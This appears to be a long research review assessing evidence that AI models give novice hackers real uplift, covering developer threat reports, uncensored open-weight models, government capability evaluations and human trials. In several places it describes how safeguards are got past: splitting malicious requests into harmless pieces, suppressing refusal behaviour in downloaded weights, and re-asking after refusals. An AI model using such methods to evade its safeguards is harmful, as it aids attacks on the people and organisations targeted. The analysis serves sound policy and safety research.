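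Even so, the report describes one development that could matter a great deal to beginners. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored group that had built software around Claude that let it carry out most steps of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100. The software set the group apart, as its range of techniques was no wider than that of many medium-risk users. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download free programs that reproduced much of that software, and several attackers in its report relied on such programs. A novice therefore no longer has to build the hardest part, though they still have to choose targets, run the program and make use of what it finds.

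OpenAI's cyber cases from October 2025 are less alarming. The company found no evidence that its models had given attackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities", and said that the Russian-speaking malware developer could have found the same help in public sources. It described a group of Chinese-language users, who mainly wanted to do familiar work faster, as technically competent but unsophisticated. They understood several fine points of encryption but protected their malware's traffic with one simple key that never changed.

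However, OpenAI's finding does not rule out novice uplift. OpenAI looked at whether the help was new, but novices don't need new techniques. An assistant that explains each step and fixes each mistake could turn public information into something a beginner can use, and a company that looked only for novelty would not count that as a gain.

The refusals that OpenAI and Anthropic describe may matter more. OpenAI's models turned down openly malicious requests, so the Russian-speaking developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into small parts. Somebody who can divide malware into harmless-looking parts and put them back together already knows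 a fair amount about how malware works. A complete beginner is more likely to ask for the whole thing and be refused. These safeguards therefore probably hold back novices more than professionals, unless the novice finds a ready-made way around them.

OpenAI's later reports add little on this point. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, stresses that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use more than one model. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, is about covert propaganda, as is the October 2026 report described in Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's reassuring findings about hackers thus date from when its models were much weaker, and they should carry less weight now.

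Google's warnings about attackers' use of AI grew steadily stronger over 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware more quickly. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use. It subtitled the September edition *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and in the title of the November edition it announced that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". That threshold concerns how independently the software works rather than how little its user knows. Townsend's (2026) headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, is similarly ambiguous, because an attacker can be short of money and staff and still be an expert.

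### Four cases, from near-novice to professional

The best-known published cases each fall short of proving realised uplift in a different way.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a person in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it on criminal forums for between $400 and $1,200. The company judged that this person could not have produced the encryption, or the parts that hide the program from security software, without Claude. Of the four cases, this is the clearest evidence of someone using AI to make up for missing skill, and AI seems to have done most of the technical work. But selling ransomware is different from breaking into a company with it. The buyers may have gained very little, since they could already rent ransomware from other criminals. The case supports the idea that AI can turn an unskilled person into a supplier. If many people did this, prices might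 fall and more beginners might buy ransomware, but that effect on attacks would be indirect, and establishing it would take other evidence.

Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations Anthropic tracked and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including details of party donors and members. They also built a dark web site where visitors could search by name for people connected to a political movement. The campaign lasted a month and relied on stolen API keys.

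The outcome here is far more serious than in the ransomware case, and the AI's part is well documented. Claude helped develop and test an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The early criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested failed to exploit even published flaws.

Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but does not establish what this attacker could do before using Claude. The attacker built their own tool for finding exposed keys, coordinated several agents, checked findings from different models against each other, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the attacker back in. Claude may have suggested all of this to a beginner. It is at least as plausible that the attacker was an experienced programmer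 with little background in hacking, or a capable hacker who had previously lacked the time. Either would have gained a lot from AI without being a novice in the sense that matters for the trigger.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes one operation as "run by Chinese undergraduates". According to Anthropic, two of the operators were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The operation therefore doesn't prove that students in general can now do what spy agencies do.

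The group set AI agents to search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of these searches turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and got into several, including an education company, where it took students' personal data. Its members were young but trained, and at least one was close to being a professional. The case shows what AI can add for someone with an ordinary technical education, who is near the "moderately skilled actor" in Amazon's threshold and well above a script kiddie.

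Anthropic also banned several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money to keep it private. They often gave an AI agent a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen password, and let it work out the steps. Anthropic writes that they often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. One of them made careless mistakes, such as exposing their own server's address and other identifying details.

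These cases resemble novice uplift but are not clear evidence of it. One of the break-ins gave access to data from about 200 client organisations, and in another the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts by familiar methods, and Anthropic calls several of the people involved advanced. Even experienced hackers start out ignorant of a particular victim's system and must learn each new network from scratch. AI did supply the ability to make sense of an unfamiliar system quickly, which beginners also lack. It is unclear whether a beginner could have used that ability without the group's stolen passwords, criminal contacts and experience of extortion.

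The four cases are evidence that AI helps criminals do more than write better emails. None of them involves a person who was shown to lack skill and who completed a break-in they could not previously have carried out or bought. The ransomware seller's case has the strongest evidence of low skill, and the hacktivist's case comes closest to such a break-in.

### How far to trust the developers

None of these reports has a comparison group. For a single attacker, the nearest substitute would be a record of what that person tried before using AI, such as old forum posts, failed attacks or court evidence about their training. Developers rarely have this because their records start when the person opens an account. They can see that someone asked Claude to fix an error, but not whether the person would otherwise have fixed it alone in an hour, asked on a forum or given up.

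Outside evidence can confirm other parts of a case. OpenAI's Chinese-language cases overlap with research by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity, and in July 2026 Microsoft described a method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic had seen a Russian espionage group use. Such evidence makes it much more likely that the attacks took place as described. It reveals little about an attacker's ability, because victims and security companies see only the finished attack, which makes the attacker look more skilled than they are if AI improved it.

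Each developer also sees only how its own models are used. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that capable attackers may choose other companies' models or open-weight ones to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understates what they do. Developers will also lose track of some beginners. If a commercial assistant refuses them, they may move to an uncensored model, and the developer will record only the blocked request. Attackers also combine models. The Chinese-language users whom OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, and OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

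Stolen and fake access also make it harder for developers to tell who is using their models. When an attacker uses somebody else's API key, the activity appears under the legitimate customer's name. The hacktivist deliberately mixed their own requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic also found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A beginner who bought that service would have believed they were using Claude, but Anthropic would have had no record of their requests.

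The companies also have conflicting interests in what they report. A dramatic report shows that a developer is vigilant, attracts press coverage and strengthens the case for its security products and preferred regulations, but every successful attack it describes is one that the company's own model helped with. Each company's report has a message that suits it. OpenAI emphasises refusals and the lack of new capabilities. Anthropic emphasises how dangerous attackers have become, but adds that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards.

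Anthropic volunteered that splitting up a request weakened its safeguards, that better detection might explain part of the rise in risk, and that its September cases were unusual. These admissions are easier to believe because they embarrass the company. They also limit what the reports can prove about novices more than any other remarks in them.

Developers could produce more useful figures without much difficulty. A developer could take a random sample of banned accounts, have reviewers judge each user's skill without knowing the outcome, and report how many low-skilled users got a working tool, how many broke into a system, and how many cases were unclear. This would give a rate rather than a few remarkable stories, though it would leave out people using other models and would not show what the same users could have done without AI.

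## Open-weight models without safeguards

A developer can ban people only from its own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a file of parameters, or weights, that will run on any powerful enough computer without an account. The developer cannot see what that person asks, so it cannot scan for misuse or ban them. It also cannot fix the safeguards on a copy it does not control, and deleting the original file does not remove copies people have already saved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also lists benefits of open models, including private hosting and safety research, some of it AISI's own.

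Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights that users download. But anyone who has the weights can change them. One method is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another is to find the internal activity associated with refusing and suppress it, which takes less computation because it needs no further training. Suppressing refusals gives the user access to whatever hacking ability the model already had, but does not increase that ability.

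Until late 2025, a person needed a working knowledge of how language models are built to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people published about 89 new uncensored models a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. A beginner can skip even that command by downloading a model that someone else has already uncensored.

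### How many uncensored models there are

10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. The copies make takedowns ineffective. One account that had published 936 of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models survive as copies elsewhere. Three accounts produced 52% of all the copies, so acting against a few repackagers would slow the spread more than acting against the thousand or so people who make the originals, though it would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

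These counts are approximate. An AI model sorted the search results, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgements. The search also missed private collections and other model-sharing sites.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar total a year earlier, with 11,598 uncensored models by March 2025. Its broader definition included models that never had safeguards. About three-quarters of the total were compressed copies. The researchers ran 84 of the models and gave each one 55 harmful requests. On average, the uncensored models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for a group of ordinary models. For requests about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%. AI graders also rated the uncensored models' answers as much more harmful. This is good evidence that the models comply, but nobody checked whether the malware worked.

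The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Ten models account for nearly half of that, and most of the ten are ordinary general-purpose models. Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI released without moderation for other people to build on, was the most popular, with almost 20 million downloads. Only 413 of the models, less than 4%, carried a label connected with offensive hacking, while 3,446 carried one for sexual role-play.

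### Why a download is not an attack

The number of times a model has been downloaded sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of attackers using it. The count can be too high because automated software can fetch the same model repeatedly, and researchers, companies and hobbyists download models for many reasons. Even someone who wants to break into a computer has to get the model running, ask for something useful, recognise whether the answer is any good and then use it on a target. The count can also be too low because one seller can download a model once and put it behind a chatbot with hundreds of customers, as WormGPT's creator did with GPT-J, and people can pass on copies that no website records.

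Programs built on uncensored models are slightly better evidence of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and its AI classifier labelled 411 of them explicitly malicious. By function, 257 were cybersecurity tools, which can serve defenders as well as attackers, and nine were dedicated malware generators. New programs began to appear much faster in mid-2025, when uncensored models became easier to install. The jump in the number of models came several months later. The difficulty of installing models seems to have held people back more than any shortage of them, as one would expect if many users are not experts.

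Internet scans give another partial view. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, has no built-in password protection, and users sometimes leave it open to anyone online. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 such computers over 293 days. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 152,137 addresses over a year of scanning, but only about 13,000 were live on an average day, and a quarter appeared on just one day.

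SentinelLABS found standard instructions for switching off guardrails on at least 201 of the 175,108 computers in its scan, or about 0.1%. The true number is probably higher, since the scan could read only instructions that were exposed. An attacker can also use an exposed computer for free while its owner pays for the electricity, though most of these computers run small models. Neither scan can detect a computer that has been set up properly, so the scans mainly count careless owners and miss criminals who keep their models private.

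### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the uncensored models that have been counted are small. In 10a Labs' data, the most common size was three to eight billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop or gaming computer. Evidence that open models are good at hacking comes from much larger models, most of which a beginner could not run at home. Anyone who cites both the thousands of uncensored models and the skill of the best open ones is usually describing two different groups of models.

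In July 2026, AISI published its comparison of the best open and closed models. AISI tested two open models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, on 70 narrow tasks such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks were at the level of a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 were at the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 were for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight were for experts with more than ten. Each model attempted every task five times. The levels describe task difficulty, and no novices took part.

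AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The models worked alone and had ten attempts each, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with similar results on the narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
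| Progress in the 32-step attack | as far as Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | less far than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |
| Cost of one full-length attempt at the 32-step attack | about $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $85) |

Anthropic makes the Opus and Sonnet models, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.3-Codex. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in the comparison solved every time, and are based on the developers' advertised prices, not what AISI paid.

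AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro did worse in the long attack than a closed model seven months older, so its lag there was more than seven months. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it may have slightly underrated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

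V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sent the model 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a published jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks in which it had to develop an exploit as an agent, seemingly because they were worded like ordinary technical work. As with commercial models, such refusals probably hold back beginners more than professionals. Removing the model's refusal training would take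 away this small protection for potential victims.

### Kimi K3 and later models

The lag in months between closed and open-weight models shows how soon a given level of skill becomes available to everyone, and it limits what a halt by closed developers could achieve. Whether that skill is enough to help a beginner depends on how high the level is, and it rose quickly in the second half of 2026.

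In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. The two institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The first model to complete it, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only that April. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tests against the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so in about half.

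Moonshot tried a different kind of safeguard with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It left material about cyberattacks out of the model's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike with refusal training, nobody can unlock a skill the model never learned, although someone with enough expertise and computing power might be able to teach it. But the model evidently learned most of the skill anyway. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material included and 33.3% for K3. General improvement in programming probably accounts for much of the gain over K3, and a company can hardly remove that from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

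AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The stronger safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos models protect the public less once people can download a model with similar abilities.

AISI judges that the lag has "broadly held" since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a separate estimate by the research group Epoch AI. On Epoch's index of cyber skills, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Closed models have also kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into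 AISI's hardest network in every completed run. That network has no deliberately planted way in. If the lag stays the same, open models will be able to do this within months.

### From GLM-5.2 to help for novices

Neither institute gave GLM-5.2 to beginners, so any conclusion about how much it helps them has to be indirect. The best available argument is a comparison with Opus 4.6, which was among the models that solved RAND's hacking challenges in a later retest. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, and CAISI independently found the two similar in overall cyber ability. GLM-5.2 could therefore probably solve many of the same challenges and give novices similar help, and no company can monitor its use or withdraw it.

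This could be wrong, partly because models with equal scores do not necessarily solve the same tasks. Two models could each solve 40 of 70 tasks and have only ten of those in common. So little overlap is unlikely here, because GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, but their similar scores are weak evidence that both can solve any particular challenge.

The difference in long attacks is more serious. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. In either case, an expert might have rescued it, but a novice usually could not, because they would have to notice that the model was stuck and know what to try instead. Weakness in long attacks could therefore limit novices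 more than one would expect from the test scores.

This objection mostly no longer applies, because later models are stronger. Kimi K3 went further than GLM-5.2 in the same attack, and K3.1 Pro performs as well as a closed model that came out four months after Opus 4.6. By the end of 2026, the case that open models can help novices no longer depends on GLM-5.2 matching Opus 4.6 at everything.

How beginners and these models work together remains untested. A beginner may misread an answer, give the model the wrong goal or abandon an approach that was working, and a benchmark without human users does not capture such mistakes. But a model that can carry out an attack alone gives its user fewer chances to make them. It is reasonable to infer that open models now offer novices substantial uplift, although the test results do not measure how much of it novices have realised.

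### What still stands in a beginner's way

Hardware is the most obvious obstacle to running a strong model privately. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which a laptop can provide. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. With the same compression, that model would need about 1,400 gigabytes, more than forty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming graphics card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips. A beginner could rent such machines but would have to configure several of them to work together, which itself takes a fair amount of technical skill.

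Hosted access removes most of this difficulty. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered K3.1 Pro through its own app, programming agent and API on the day it announced the model, before the weights were available. Other companies can also host open models, and competition between them helps keep prices low. Based on AISI's figures, a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack with GLM-5.2 costs slightly less than a month of access to WormGPT 4.

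But a hosted model has an operator, who can keep records, add filters and close accounts. A beginner who uses one gets a strong model without the privacy that makes open weights so hard to police. Some hosts openly sell access to uncensored models. 10a Labs describes a commercial marketplace that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one based on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of K3.1 Pro.

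| Way of using an open model | Strength of the model | Main difficulty for a beginner | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small uncensored model at home | low | getting useful answers | nobody |
| Leading model on rented machines | high | cost and setup | the rental company, to a limited extent |
| Leading model through a hosted service | high | remaining refusals and account checks | the host |
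| Uncensored model through a hosted service | usually lower | getting useful answers | the host, if it looks |

None of these options gives a beginner a strong, private, fully uncensored model without effort. Criminal sellers can make this easier by doing the setup for their customers, and hosts may start to offer uncensored versions of larger models. Access is therefore likely to get easier, but the remaining difficulty means that the best open model's test score can overstate the capability available to a typical novice.

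The beginner also needs software that turns the model into an agent. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American consulting firm Booz Allen, argues that testing a model by itself understates the risk, because the danger increasingly comes from the combination of model, software and tools. This is right about well-equipped attackers. But tests like AISI's and CAISI's can overstate the risk from novices, because the experts supplied a working system and a beginner has to find one. The free programs that Anthropic described in September have made finding one easier.

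Even a beginner with all of this in place would face a harder task than the models did in AISI's test. "The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already inside the network, contains a planted path to the goal, and has no defenders watching for intruders. A novice attacking a real company would first have to get in, perhaps by buying a stolen password, and could be caught while the agent was still working out what to do next.

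## Experiments that give novices AI and measure the result

The most direct evidence of how beginners work with AI comes from experiments with people. Aguirre and colleagues ran one at RAND for AISI, which wanted to know how much AI helps would-be attackers who are not experts.

### The RAND trial

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, in some cases including cybersecurity. Only half could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

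Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to run any code themselves, interpret the results and decide what to ask next. They had eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains of differing difficulty.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so we can learn little about uplift from them. If everyone fails, the measured gain in completed attacks is zero whether AI was useless or helped people complete nine-tenths of the chain.

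On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. But the estimated effects of AI on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

### Why an 18-point gain can be insignificant

Suppose that 25 novices have AI, 25 do not, and about half of each group succeeds. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is:

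margin = 1.96 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n₀*)

Here *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of people with and without AI. When both success rates are near 0.5, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 28 percentage points either way. A measured gain of 18 points would then be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 46-point gain.

RAND's groups were probably not much larger than this. If the 157 people were split evenly across two or three skill tiers and each tier was then halved, each group would have between 26 and 39 people. The table gives the margin for several group sizes, along with the trial's power, which is the chance of finding a significant result if AI really did raise success by 18 points, from 41% to 59%.

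| People in each group | 95% margin | Power to detect a real 18-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±28 points | 25% |
| 40 | ±22 points | 37% |
| 120 | ±13 points | 81% |
| 200 | ±10 points | 96% |

A trial with 25 people in each group would fail to detect a real gain of this size three times out of four, so a finding of no significant effect does not show that AI has no effect. To show that AI makes no important difference, a trial needs a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any important difference. If a 10-point gain counts as important, even a trial with 200 people in each group would barely rule one out, and only if the measured gain were exactly zero. Policymakers cannot tell from RAND's result whether novices gained more or less than 10 points.

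The trial was large enough to rule out that the chatbots of 2025 turned most novices into competent attackers. But the failures on the harder chains are weaker evidence than they look, because even if all 25 people in a group fail, their true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. Among thousands of real attackers, that rate would mean many break-ins.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is less certain than either result alone, because it subtracts one uncertain difference from another. If all four groups had 25 people, the margin of error on that 13-point gap would be about 39 points. Aguirre and colleagues reasonably say they have limited evidence that novices gained more, although it agrees with studies in other fields that found AI helped the least skilled people most.

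### Help short of a finished attack

AI helped the novices most with the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than making every step easier. That could matter more outside the laboratory than completion rates show, because a beginner who gets past the first obstacle has a reason to keep trying. The researchers therefore warn companies to expect more persistent attackers.

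Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures were also not statistically significant. They cover only people who finished, who may differ between the two groups even though participants were assigned at random. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI would include slower people, and the true gain in speed would be larger than 2.2 times.

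Guardrails also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up attempts. An equally capable uncensored model would not have refused, so the trial probably understates what the same novices could have achieved with one.

These results all suggest that AI gave novices some help, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same people. If the group with AI happened to contain slightly more capable novices, its completion rate, speed and early progress would all have looked better.

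As part of their tests of AI-written code for script kiddies, Che and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that offers independent support. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with AI-written code for some attempts and only internet access for the others. Participants got 0.88 steps further on average with the code (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). The interval excludes zero, but its lower end is only a sixth of a step.

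The researchers also calculated an effect for each task separately and combined the eight results. This gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference, so the result was not significant. The two analyses do not really conflict, since eight tasks provide much less information than 101 attempts. But the first result is better evidence about these eight tasks than about cyberattacks in general.

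Beginners mostly fail, but counting steps still captures improvement when someone gets from step two to step three. However, an extra step may be worth nothing to a criminal, since someone who completes only four steps of a five-step theft hasn't stolen anything.

Che and colleagues also report that the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. This fits the idea that AI helps the least skilled most, but some of the improvement may not be due to AI. People who do badly once tend to do better the next time because part of their bad result was bad luck.

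### RAND's retest with an agent

The RAND trial was out of date when it appeared in May 2026, because its best models dated from August 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about fourfold between August and May.

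RAND reached the same conclusion when it reran its own challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all of the human participants had failed to solve in eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts without any meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only occasionally to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

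They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, and that beginners can probably already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. Script kiddies would no longer have to find a ready-made tool for each known flaw. Installing the software may still put off some people, but a chatbot can help with that too.

The retest is very good evidence of available uplift. In the original trial, which serves as a rough baseline, almost no novice could finish the harder chains without AI. In the retest, the agent finished them with hardly any human input. Open models probably offer similar help by now.

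But no novices took part, so it was not a second human trial. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) defines "help" in its own tests as what an agent achieves alone, not as an improvement in human performance. RAND's researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, so they had good reason to continue when an agent seemed stuck. They could also tell a stopped process from a slow one, which a novice might not be able to do.

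In one run, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. They treat this mainly as a warning to victims who do not clean up properly after a break-in, but it also means that at least one of their results understates the work needed to attack an untouched system.

None of these objections makes it likely that novices with agents would do as badly as RAND's novices did with chatbots. The human share of the work was too small for that. A small trial could confirm this, because large effects are easy to detect. If eight of ten novices with an agent completed one of the harder chains and none of ten without AI did, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand trials.

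### Chatbots and agents built on the same models

The retest replaced the 2025 models with better ones and the chatbot with an agent. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, come closer to separating the effects of these two changes. They ran a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest with 17 newly written challenges. They studied 41 of the 95 contestants, who could use a chat assistant built on three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). They then gave the same challenges to agents running on the same models.

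People were often the weak part of these human-AI teams. Many contestants pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. They were relaying commands and output between the assistant and the computer, which an agent does by itself and faster.

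Contestants with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 62% for experienced AI users. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, and succeeded 13% of the time. These results fit Hughes and colleagues' findings from criminal forums. People with little AI experience made up slightly more than half of the participants but ran into 91% of the guardrail problems. One of them, for example, had asked outright for a target's social security number.

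The best agent, a commercial product running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, enough for third place. An agent can therefore get far better results from a model than most people do by chatting with it.

The agents still needed a strong model. The best agent's score fell to 1,100 with Haiku 3.5. Agent software would therefore probably help someone running a small uncensored model at home much less than it would help someone using a leading model.

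This was not a clean experiment on novices. Skilled people set up the agents, which had up to three attempts at each challenge. Contestants rated their own expertise, and there was no randomly chosen group without AI. Still, the agents did much better than most human teams, so the models' limitations alone probably don't fully explain novices' poor results with chatbots in 2025.

Some beginners did well with the chat assistant. One contestant with no experience in any of the subjects used it as a tutor, asking questions and applying the answers to later tasks. This contestant finished second among the complete beginners, and complained mainly of not knowing what to ask.

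Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a beginner who used an agent on practice challenges for almost a year. The agent helped her get started by giving her an overview and a structure. But she was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience in operating and engineering computer systems. With one participant and no control group, the study can suggest how an agent might help someone with a technical background, but it can't show how much an agent helps novices.

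### What people add to an agent

The best recent experiment casts some doubt on the idea that a user's skill should hardly matter if an agent can do everything. In *Beyond Automation*, published in November, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired people of similar experience and randomly assigned one member of each pair to use Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model and the other to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company.

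All 40 participants got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. But 13 of the 20 with AI reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, a gain of 50 percentage points. The margin of error is about 26 points either way by the formula used earlier, which ignores the pairing, so even an experiment this small can distinguish a large effect from chance. The participants with AI also found almost three times as many security weaknesses.

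The participants were not novices. Only one person in each group was in the lowest experience category, and even that category required practical project work. The trial shows that an agent can greatly help trained people, but not how much it would help script kiddies. No randomised trial seems to have given an agent to complete novices yet.

Yu and colleagues also let the agent attack the network alone, with the same model and time limit. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average participant in either group, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one web application that gave it no way in. One participant's agent got stuck on the same application but reached the internal network after the participant told it to try another.

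In another case, the AI reported that it had run out of options. The participant told it to search more widely, and the AI got in. A different participant accepted a similar report and stopped. Beginners might be more likely to accept such a report, since they have less basis for doubting it.

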